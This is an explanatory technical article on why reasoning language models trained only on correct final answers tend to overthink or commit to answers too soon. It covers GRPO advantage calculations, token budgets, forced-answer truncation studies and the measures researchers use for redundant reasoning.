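# Why reasoning models waste tokens or answer too soon when trained on final answers alone

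## Reasoning models, rewards for correct answers, and token budgets

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives a final answer. This raises accuracy on mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps. It also takes time and costs money, because the model generates the working one token, or piece of text, at a time, and each token is charged for. Some problems need a lot of working and others almost none, and models often write too much or too little.

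Reasoning models can reason for too long or answer too soon. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning*, a set of slides by Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) for the machine-learning conference ICML, shows a model answering 2+2. It counts two apples and two more to get 4, then writes "Wait, is that right?", derives 4 again from the fact that 2 plus 1 is 3, and carries on writing. This is overthinking, which means continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer. It uses extra tokens and can even lead the model to abandon that answer. Now suppose that a model with a limit of 30,000 tokens tries one approach to a mathematical olympiad problem for 4,000 tokens, gets stuck and guesses. This is premature commitment if further reasoning within the limit would have substantially raised the chance of being right.

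The olympiad case is invented, but real models may behave similarly. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares failed attempts at problems on four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average length of a failed attempt fell from 79,100 tokens to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simplest explanation, according to the paper, is that models abandon a line of reasoning sooner when the problem is hard. The token counts don't show whether longer attempts would have succeeded.

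### Tokens and reasoning traces

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A conventional language model starts its reply immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, closes it with a special marker, and then writes the reply. The trace works like scratch paper because the model can refer back to anything in it at every later step.

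In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) uses "reasoning model" to mean a model that outputs an intermediate trace, and cautions that the term doesn't imply the model reasons as people do. OpenAI's o1 popularized such models in 2024. In July 2026, Raschka described them as a standard part of new releases, often with settings for how much effort the model should spend.

### Learning from final answers

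Training uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, for each problem, and the program gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and repeats the process with new problems.

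*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that supervised training teaches the model to match a demonstration token by token. Under an outcome reward, a rollout can earn full credit even if it looks nothing like the textbook solution.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the recipe famous. The Chinese company DeepSeek described training a reasoning model with rewards for correct final answers and for following the required format. It placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts for each.

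DeepSeek had introduced the algorithm itself a year earlier, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its name is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An algorithm of this kind needs a baseline, some idea of what reward to expect on a given problem, so that it can tell a good rollout from an ordinary one. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model, the critic, to supply it. GRPO does without the critic and compares the rollouts on one problem with each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

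$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Take four rollouts on one problem, two of them right, with lengths made up for the purpose:

| Rollout | Tokens | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
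|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 5,200 | right | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 900 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 6,100 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A right answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(k/N)(1-k/N)}$ for the rewards when $k$ of $N$ rollouts are right. If only one of the four had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving the success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO,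 and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) equates the size of the update with the amount of disagreement among the group's rewards.

The column of token counts played no part in the calculation. Rollout 2 took more than seven times as many tokens as rollout 1 and has the same advantage. The advantage also attaches to the rollout as a whole. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, the paper behind the ICML slides, point out that if a model finds some way to succeed in the end, training reinforces every stretch of the trace equally, whatever each stretch contributed. (GRPO as people actually implement it has some biases that do involve length, but they are side effects of the formula and nobody put them there to encourage brevity.)

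### The training budget and the deployment budget

The training budget is the largest number of tokens a rollout may use during training. The developer sets it, mostly based on computing cost. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a budget of 32,768 tokens for roughly the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. *PAEC* (2026), a paper on a refinement of this kind of training, reports 3,072. Qu and colleagues, whose models averaged about 8,000 tokens per response on the evaluation problems, report a training budget of 16,000, but their appendix lists 24,576 for the reinforcement-learning runs.

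Models do not always use their full token budget. Two GRPO runs in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ended with answers averaging 652 and 831 tokens under a training budget of 10,240. The paper's alternative method made its largest gains over these two runs. Part of those gains may come from avoiding very short answers, but the experiments do not isolate that effect.

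When a rollout hits the token limit, generation stops, even mid-sentence. The rollout usually has no final answer to check, so it gets no reward. If other rollouts in the group succeeded, the unfinished one gets a negative advantage, and the model learns to avoid what it did in that rollout. *PAEC* describes this as an implicit selection pressure against very long responses. In its runs, about a tenth of the responses hit the limit at the start of training.

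Many developers think it is unfair to penalize sound reasoning that merely ran out of room. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this by masking unfinished rollouts so that they don't affect the update. But masking also removes an incentive to finish. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, found that the more unfinished rollouts the trainers masked, the faster outputs grew and the closer they settled to the limit. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports an extreme case, using PPO with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When unfinished rollouts were left out of every update, the reward among finished rollouts rose, while the share of rollouts that never finished approached 100%. Two teams can both say that they reward only correct answers and still give their models quite different incentives about length, depending on how they treat rollouts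 that hit the limit.

The deployment budget is the largest number of tokens the model may use on a problem after deployment. Whoever runs the model sets it, often without knowing what the training budget was. Sometimes a cap is necessary. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that small Qwen models never closed their reasoning trace on a fair number of prompts, and had to be forced out of it after 32,000 tokens to get usable scores.

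A tight token limit at deployment can sharply reduce a reasoning model's accuracy, and accuracy without a limit is a poor guide to accuracy under one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under progressively lower limits. At 1,000 tokens, all six scored zero on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, because the limit cut their reasoning short. On the easier MATH-500 problems, Step-Flash-196B-11B scored 48.6% at that limit, the highest of the six, although it had the lowest accuracy without a limit.

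### Forced answers

An operator who interrupts a model can close its reasoning trace and make it answer immediately from what it has written so far. Researchers use these forced answers to find out how far a model had got at a chosen point in its reasoning.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give a clear example. They take the question and the first part of the model's own trace, close the trace, add the words "Final answer:", and let the model write at most 48 more tokens. All this happens on a copy, so the original reasoning can continue undisturbed. One of their questions says that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asks for Allen's age ten years from now. The correct answer is 109. The model Qwen3-32B wrote a trace of 1,060 tokens, and its forced answers along the way were these:

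| Reasoning tokens before the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Allen is 99 now, so the first answer was right except that it left out the ten years. The next two numbers were wrong. By 512 tokens the model could give the correct answer, and the second half of the trace only confirmed it. Results like these can be used to measure redundant reasoning, meaning tokens that don't change the chance of a correct final answer.

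A single forced answer is either right or wrong, so estimating the chance of success takes several samples. In their analysis of a DeepSeek model, Qu and colleagues sampled eight forced answers at each cut. Their prompt, written in the first person, begins "Time is up" and instructs the model to stop thinking and answer from what it already has. They allow up to 4,096 tokens for the answer, while Dong and colleagues allow 48. In one of Qu and colleagues' sample traces, the cut falls just after the model has set up an integral, and the model evaluates it in its reply and gets the right probability, 502/2009. The model did some of its reasoning after the cut, which a 48-token limit would hardly have allowed. Forced-answer accuracies from studies with such different rules are not directly comparable.

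*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy for seven current reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy was 53.4% with no reasoning, 65.5% with a budget of 500 tokens, 71.7% with 1,500, and 76.9% when the models could reason to the end. These figures include questions where a model finished within the budget and gave its own answer. When the 1,500-token limit interrupted the reasoning and forced an answer, accuracy was only 56.4%.

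Even that number may understate what the traces contained. Wang and colleagues gave the same unfinished traces to Jev, a separate model that picks among the options without writing anything, and it chose correctly in 64.8% of cases. Jev also does well on these questions without a trace, so its lead comes partly from its own knowledge. Still, a wrong forced answer can mean either that the reasoning had not yet reached the correct answer or that the model made poor use of reasoning that had.

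### The argument of Qu and colleagues

In a March 2025 paper presented at ICML that year, Qu and colleagues argued that when the typical solution is much shorter than the token budget used in training, an outcome reward gives the model no incentive to be succinct, and training encourages redundant tokens. They also argued that training a model to succeed in the fewest tokens can make it commit to an answer too soon on complex problems, where it should use more tokens to find the right approach.

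According to this argument, overthinking comes from a reward that ignores length, and premature commitment comes from a different reward meant to correct this. The correction is tempting because a model that has learned to use a generous training budget may not finish within a smaller deployment budget, even one that is ample for the problem.

Qu and colleagues also criticize outcome rewards on hard problems. If every rollout fails, one that was on the right track gets the same reward as one that was wrong from the start. Under GRPO both have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the difference.

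## What counts as redundant reasoning and how it is measured

Researchers have used the word "overthinking" for at least three behaviors. A model may reach the right answer and then repeat or recheck it without effect. It may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Or it may search at length on a problem it cannot solve. Stopping sooner would save tokens in all three cases, but it would raise accuracy only where the model was about to abandon a right answer. On a hard problem, it could cut off a search that was about to succeed.

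### Repetition, abandoned answers and fruitless search

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of repetition from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training them to imitate its output. The model had to work out how old a man called Bill was when he first saw Halley's comet. It reaches the correct answer, 15, but keeps restating it, in a trace of 31,919 tokens. Its final reply still gives 15, but describes the problem as being about the first appearance of a bird.

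A model that abandons a correct answer can waste tokens and also get the problem wrong. For example, it might count the arrangements in a combinatorics problem correctly, then mistakenly suspect that it counted some of them twice and subtract them.

Shim and colleagues illustrate fruitless search with a problem from the AIME contest. Two players take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last one wins. The task is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. These are the sizes that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, so the answer is 809. The same small model used 16,482 tokens on the problem, contradicted itself about which positions lose, wrote that it had to give up, and answered 2,022.

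Shim and colleagues label this trace "underthinking". Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, use the opposite word for similar behavior, calling reasoning on tasks beyond the model's capacity "pure overthinking". They tested Qwen3-235B-A22B on date arithmetic at five levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, its traces averaged 3,079 words and it got 45.37% of the questions right. But it got only 8.66% right without a trace, so the reasoning helped on average.

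If overthinking means continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer, it includes repetition and abandoning that answer, but not a search that never finds one. The tokens in a failed search are still redundant if they did not change the model's chance of success, but this is hard to establish because a longer or better search might have worked.

### Tokens up to the first correct solution

The best-known early measure comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which examined the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They defined a solution as any part of a response that explicitly contains an answer, and used another language model to split each response into solutions. When asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. It stated the answer, broke the sum into steps, counted objects, subtracted to check, and later tried binary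 and Roman numerals.

Their measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of its tokens that a model has used when it first arrives at a correct answer. Averaged over $N$ problems, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1\,\frac{f_1}{t_1} + c_2\,\frac{f_2}{t_2} + \cdots + c_N\,\frac{f_N}{t_N}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $f_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct solution anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. QwQ's first solution to 2 plus 3 took 39 tokens, so that response scores 39/901, or 4.3%.

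On three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from elementary-school questions to high-school competitions, QwQ averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 solutions per response and R1 between 4.3 and 4.5. Both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. On the two easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, QwQ averaged 3.7 and R1 4.6, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on the two hardest, even though the hard problems took more tokens overall. When a response contained a correct answer, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. Outcome efficiency was between 41.9% and 52.3%, so roughly half of the tokens came after the first correct answer.

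Some of those later tokens introduced new approaches. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the 13 solutions to 2 plus 3 by approach, and it found seven groups. Counting the first use of each approach as useful raises the efficient share of that response from 4.3% to 35.8%.

Outcome efficiency is awkward to interpret because it mixes accuracy with brevity. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model that writes one solution per problem, scored 75.4% on MATH-500 simply because it got 75.4% of the problems right. R1 got 96.4% right and scored 51.0%. And since $c_i$ requires only that a correct solution appear somewhere, a response that abandons the right answer can score the same as one that keeps it. (Shim and colleagues use a variant that gives zero to any response whose final answer is wrong.)

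### Cutting the trace at successive points

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measure overthinking by forcing a model to answer at different points in its reasoning. They divide a finished trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens, cut it before the first step and after each one, and sample 16 forced answers at every cut.

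Let $L(k)$ be the number of reasoning tokens up to cut $k$, let $P(k)$ be the share of the 16 forced answers that are right, and let $n$ be the last cut. The reference point $k^*$ is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy:

$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : P(k) = \max_{0 \le j \le n} P(j)\Big\}$$

Two measures follow from it:

$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{accuracy loss} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

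The overthinking ratio is the share of the trace that comes after the reference point. The accuracy loss is how much less often the model is right at the end of the trace than at that point.

Here is an invented trace of 4,000 tokens, with fewer cuts than the real method would make:

| Tokens kept | What the model has just written | Right forced answers, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 2 |
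| 800 | an equation | 5 |
| 1,600 | its first solution, which is right | 14 |
| 2,400 | a second derivation of the same answer | 16 |
| 3,200 | a doubt about a special case | 9 |
| 4,000 | a return to the first answer | 12 |

The first correct solution arrives at 1,600 tokens, so outcome efficiency is 1,600/4,000 = 40%, and the other 60% of the trace counts as waste. Forced-answer accuracy peaks at 2,400 tokens, so the overthinking ratio is 1 − 2,400/4,000 = 40%. The accuracy loss is 100% − 75% = 25 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' measure counts the second derivation as redundant, but the truncation method counts it as useful because it made the model's answers more reliable. Only the accuracy loss reflects the damage done by the model's doubt.

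Guan and colleagues applied the method to six models and 963 questions, with 16 traces per question. The questions come from three years of AIME, from MATH-500, from GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice graduate-level science) and from LiveCodeBench (programming). Each cell gives the overthinking ratio in percent, then the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
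|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.4 / 3.02 | 45.4 / 1.66 | 35.4 / 16.15 | 49.1 / 9.89 | 41.1 / 7.68 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.4 / 2.52 | 89.3 / 1.24 | 71.6 / 14.23 | 57.6 / 18.28 | 70.5 / 9.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 / 1.53 | 92.0 / 1.73 | 73.9 / 10.69 | 68.2 / 8.63 | 74.4 / 5.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 / 9.76 | 82.4 / 2.82 | 58.8 / 25.64 | 62.8 / 15.37 | 66.7 / 13.40 |
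| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.0 / 7.52 | 79.3 / 1.80 | 65.2 / 18.73 | 55.9 / 9.95 | 64.8 / 9.50 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.9 / 4.96 | 84.6 / 1.75 | 63.6 / 16.42 | 66.2 / 12.40 | 68.6 / 8.88 |
| Average | 57.2 / 4.88 | 78.8 / 1.83 | 61.4 / 16.98 | 59.9 / 12.42 | 64.3 / 9.03 |

For every model except GPT-OSS-20B, more than half of the reasoning came after the reference point on all four groups. A higher overthinking ratio doesn't always come with a larger accuracy loss. MATH-500 has the highest ratio and the smallest loss, which suggests that the models are repeating themselves on problems they have already solved. GPQA-Diamond has a lower ratio and by far the largest loss.

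The averages probably overstate both kinds of overthinking. If every forced answer in a trace is wrong, the highest accuracy is zero, and the model reaches it before writing anything. The formulas then give an overthinking ratio of 100% with no accuracy loss. Fruitless search therefore raises the ratio just as repetition does, and an unknown share of the 64.3% comes from fruitless search.

Chance also inflates the figures, because the reference point is the best of many noisy measurements. If a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50% at each of 20 cuts, and each cut is sampled 16 times, the highest-scoring cut will average about 73%. The formulas will then give a loss of 23 points even though the model's true accuracy never changed. Real forced answers are often more consistent than that, so the effect should be smaller. Still, Guan and colleagues' own check found that using 4 samples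 per cut instead of 16 would have raised the average ratio to 74.7% and the loss to 11.07 points. More than 16 samples would presumably lower both figures further.

The limit on forced answers also matters. It was 4,096 tokens, as in Qu and colleagues' experiments, which is longer than the average MATH-500 trace of 3,678 tokens. The six models still solved 69.1% of MATH-500 problems on average when they were cut off before any reasoning. They may have repeated some of the apparently redundant reasoning in their forced answers.

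*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead classifies steps as efficient or inefficient, deletes all the inefficient ones, and has the model answer again from what remains. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Like the truncation results, this indicates that much of a typical trace contributes little to the answer.

### Right answers that turn wrong

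In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to count abandoned answers directly. They ran two 32-billion-parameter models at 32 reasoning budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, they appended "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the budget, they forced an answer. A change from right to wrong between one budget and the next is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip.

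On 60 AIME problems, the R1-distilled model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA-Diamond, it peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. Accuracy peaked with far fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones. The researchers read 80 negative flips, in which a correct answer became wrong, and found that the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer in 54 of them. In another 16, it had tried a second valid method and made a mistake. They attributed the remaining 10 to degraded text.

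The paper's main result is that negative flips outnumber positive ones from about 7,000 tokens on, but the counts behind it can't be right. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues list 43 positive flips and 61 negative ones on AIME, a net loss of 18 right answers out of 60. That would lower accuracy by 30 points, but their accuracy table shows a rise from 53.8% to 54.9% over the same range.

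Prompting a model with "Wait" may also create the doubt that the experiment sets out to measure. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length even in 312 traces that passed 8,000 tokens without any prompting, from 52.1% for traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. But models write longer traces on harder problems, so accuracy would fall with length even if the extra tokens did no harm.

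The hand-read cases are good evidence that models abandon right answers, but how often they do so is much less clear. Average accuracy fell only slightly after its peak in both of Zhou and colleagues' tests, and chance inflates the larger losses that Guan and colleagues report.

### OptimalThinkingBench

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores models on questions that need little reasoning and on problems that need a lot, without examining their reasoning traces. The easy half has 1,460 questions, such as how long a one-meter steel rod is in centimeters. A language model wrote 1,327 of them, and the researchers kept a question only if all eight sampled answers matched the reference. The rest are easy problems from the MATH dataset.

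A right answer after $T$ reasoning tokens earns $1 - T/1{,}000$ points, or nothing once $T$ reaches 1,000. A wrong answer earns nothing. (This is equivalent to the paper's definition of the score as the area under a curve.) The hard half has 610 puzzles and competition problems and is scored on accuracy alone. The researchers chose puzzle types on which a small reasoning model beat a far larger model that wasn't using a reasoning trace. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two halves, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

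In the version of October 2025, Aggarwal and colleagues evaluated 33 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Easy: accuracy (%) | Easy: average reasoning tokens | Easy: score | Hard: accuracy (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
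| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, not thinking | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score. Turning on Qwen's reasoning raised its accuracy on the easy questions by 1.4 points, which took 1,632 tokens per question, and nearly tripled its accuracy on the hard ones. These models are now more than a year old, so the ranking doesn't show how current ones compare.

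This design avoids having to decide which tokens in a trace were useful. If nearly every model can answer a question without reasoning, long reasoning on it is probably wasted. On the hard half, though, a wrong answer lowers the score equally whether the model stopped after 500 tokens or 50,000. Aggarwal and colleagues call poor performance there underthinking, but models may do poorly for reasons other than answering too soon.

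### Lucky guesses, remembered answers and checks that find nothing

Suppose a model picks option C on a four-option question for a bad reason, and C happens to be right. Chen and colleagues' measure counts any careful work that follows as redundant. Sampling several forced answers helps if the model guesses only when forced to answer, because it will then choose C only about a quarter of the time, and its accuracy will rise once it has a real argument. Sampling doesn't help if the model has already written in its trace that the answer is C, because all 16 forced answers will probably repeat it. If the model then notices that its argument for C fails and settles on B, the trace shows a large accuracy loss, even though the model was right to reject the argument. Such guesses may account for part of the large loss on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice.

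A model that met a contest problem in its training data may recall the answer at once, which gives an overthinking ratio of 100%. That figure is correct in a narrow sense, because the reasoning added nothing to the chance of success. But it is little evidence of how the model would handle a new problem, and a reader may still need the derivation to check the answer. Without any reasoning trace, Guan and colleagues' three R1-distilled models answered between 20% and 24% of AIME problems correctly, while their two Qwen models answered less than 2% correctly. Memory could explain some of that gap, but so could working that the distilled models wrote into their answers, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two.

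A check that finds no mistake is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a model's first answers are right on 90 of 100 problems. It uses 500 tokens to check each answer, corrects half of its mistakes, and never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Under outcome efficiency, the check counts as waste in the 90 traces where the first answer was right, even though the model could correct the five mistakes only by checking every answer. The checks used 50,000 tokens, or 10,000 for each additional right answer, and whether that is too many depends on how much a right answer is worth.

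### The hindsight objection

Measuring redundancy from the first correct answer requires an answer key, which the model doesn't have. The model has only its own working, in which a right first answer and a wrong one may look much the same.

The objection applies to more than one measure of redundancy. Zhang and colleagues compare Qwen3-235B-A22B with and without a reasoning trace on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and conclude that 80% of the extra computation brought no gain. The model solved 74.75% of the problems without a trace and 91.50% with one. Most of its reasoning was bound to go to problems it could solve without a trace, but nothing in the input identified those problems.

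Forced answers partly address this problem. One can compare average forced-answer accuracy before and after the check over many problems, instead of judging each check by whether the first answer in that trace was right. In the example above, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, so the checks were useful even though 95 out of 100 corrected nothing. If the average had stayed at 90%, the habit of checking would have been redundant, because the checks either fixed no mistakes or changed as many right answers to wrong as wrong answers to right.

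Guan and colleagues compare neighboring cuts in this way. Early in a trace, an additional step raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. Later, most steps made no difference, and in some ranges more steps lowered accuracy than raised it. This result doesn't depend on picking the best cut afterwards, so it is better evidence of redundancy than the 64.3% figure. However, only long traces reach the later cuts, and some of those will be failed searches.

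The overthinking ratio is still open to the objection that it relies on hindsight, since finding $k^*$ requires both the answer key and the finished trace. Guan and colleagues treat $k^*$ as a reference point and don't suggest that a model could have known to stop there. Even if the average stays flat, a few traces may have needed a late check, and a practical stopping rule would have to recognize them from what the model has written so far.

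Zhang and colleagues propose that overthinking begins when the marginal return on further reasoning drops below a chosen threshold. This definition makes the trade-off between tokens and accuracy explicit, but someone still has to set the threshold, and a sensible value depends on the task. Ten thousand tokens for one more right answer might be reasonable when checking a proof but far too many when converting meters to centimeters.

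### Which models waste the most

Two papers from September 2026 appear to disagree about whether larger models use fewer tokens to reason. Shim and colleagues compared versions of the open model Olmo-3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school word problems. The smaller models used more tokens and were less accurate. At each size, versions tuned by reinforcement learning used more tokens than versions trained only on demonstrations, and were modestly more accurate. Shim and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to a reward that does not penalize token use, but the comparison does not isolate the reward from other differences in training.

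In the R1-distilled family, the smaller model also wrote longer responses. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 14,195 tokens per response and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 7,266. The gap was much narrower on GSM-Plus, where they averaged 590 and 521 tokens.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied five R1-distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and looking up an item in a list. Larger models could handle longer lists and strings, but their correct answers were not systematically shorter. On the lookup task, doubling a model's size shortened its output by an estimated 2%, with a 95% interval from 20% shorter to 19% longer.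 With only five models, the study could have missed a moderate gain in efficiency.

Much of the disagreement may come from which answers each study counted. Shim and colleagues averaged over all responses, while Laber and colleagues kept only the correct ones. Suppose two models both take 3,000 tokens when they succeed and 15,000 when they fail. If the small one succeeds on 30% of problems and the large one on 60%, their averages will be 11,400 and 7,800 tokens, even though both use the same number of tokens on problems they solve. Keeping only correct answers also introduces bias, because a weak model may succeed mainly on the instances where it had no trouble, which would make its correct answers look short. The task matters too, since adding 100 numbers takes about 100 additions for a model of any size, which leaves less room for a shortcut than a contest problem does.

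Neither paper's token counts measure redundancy directly. Guan and colleagues' results come closer, and show no clear trend with model size. Among the R1-distilled models, the overthinking ratio was 66.7%, 64.8% and 68.6% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote slightly shorter traces than Qwen3-4B, averaging 10,031 tokens against 10,970, but a larger share of each trace came after the reference point. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 4,963 tokens and had the lowest ratio of the six models, with the second-highest accuracy after Qwen3-30B-A3B. In this small group, model family made more difference than size.

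## Why a reward for correctness alone does not favour short solutions

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If the token budget during training is far larger than the usual length of a solution, almost every rollout has room to finish. Short and long correct rollouts then earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the short ones. Qu and colleagues illustrate this in their ICML slides with two traces on an easy problem that "get rewarded the same way".

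Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version. If a model succeeds within the budget with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1 - p) = p$$

When the reward depends only on correctness, length matters only because the model must finish in time. Two models that always succeed both score 1, even if one uses twice as many tokens. Ayoub and colleagues favour the shorter solution by multiplying the reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each reasoning token, which works like a small length penalty.

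### Eight correct rollouts under two budgets

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts on one problem, and all eight would reach the right answer if given enough tokens. The lengths below are invented, and the advantages follow GRPO's formula.

| Tokens needed | Reward, 16,000-token budget | Advantage | Reward, 4,000-token budget | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
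| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 4,400 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4,800 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5,300 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Under the larger budget, every rollout has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the smaller budget, four rollouts hit the limit before they answer. Their advantage becomes −1, and that of the short rollouts becomes +1. Training now makes long solutions less probable, although the reward rule hasn't changed. The 1,000-token rollout still gets the same advantage as the 3,000-token one.

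When some rollouts are wrong, the correct ones still all get the same advantage, but training could change the average length by accident. It would discourage long rollouts if the wrong ones happened to be the longest, or short rollouts if the wrong ones were the shortest.

Groups in which every rollout earns the same reward can be very common. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems, from a pool that leaned toward easy ones. The model solved 56.8% of the problems on all eight attempts and 17.4% on none, so a reward for correctness alone would give zero advantage on about three quarters of them. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones.

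### When the training budget is too small

The argument depends on a generous token budget, but developers often train with tight ones. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on the mathematics dataset DeepScaleR with budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Before training, its median response to these problems was 19,056 tokens, and 79% of its responses didn't finish within 8,000. The reward had no length term, and a rollout that hit the limit without an answer earned zero.

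On AIME problems with 64,000 tokens available, training with the smaller budget cut the average response from 27,320 tokens to 4,970, and training with the larger budget cut it to 6,220. The model trained with 4,000 tokens scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original when both had 4,000 tokens to use, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000.

The researchers also trained the model with an 8,000-token budget on GSM8K, where the problems are easier and the median response was 3,744 tokens. Only 24% of responses exceeded the limit before training. On AIME with 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 6.8 points lower than the original, compared with 22.3 points lower for a matching run on DeepScaleR. Each run used only one random seed, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the argument.

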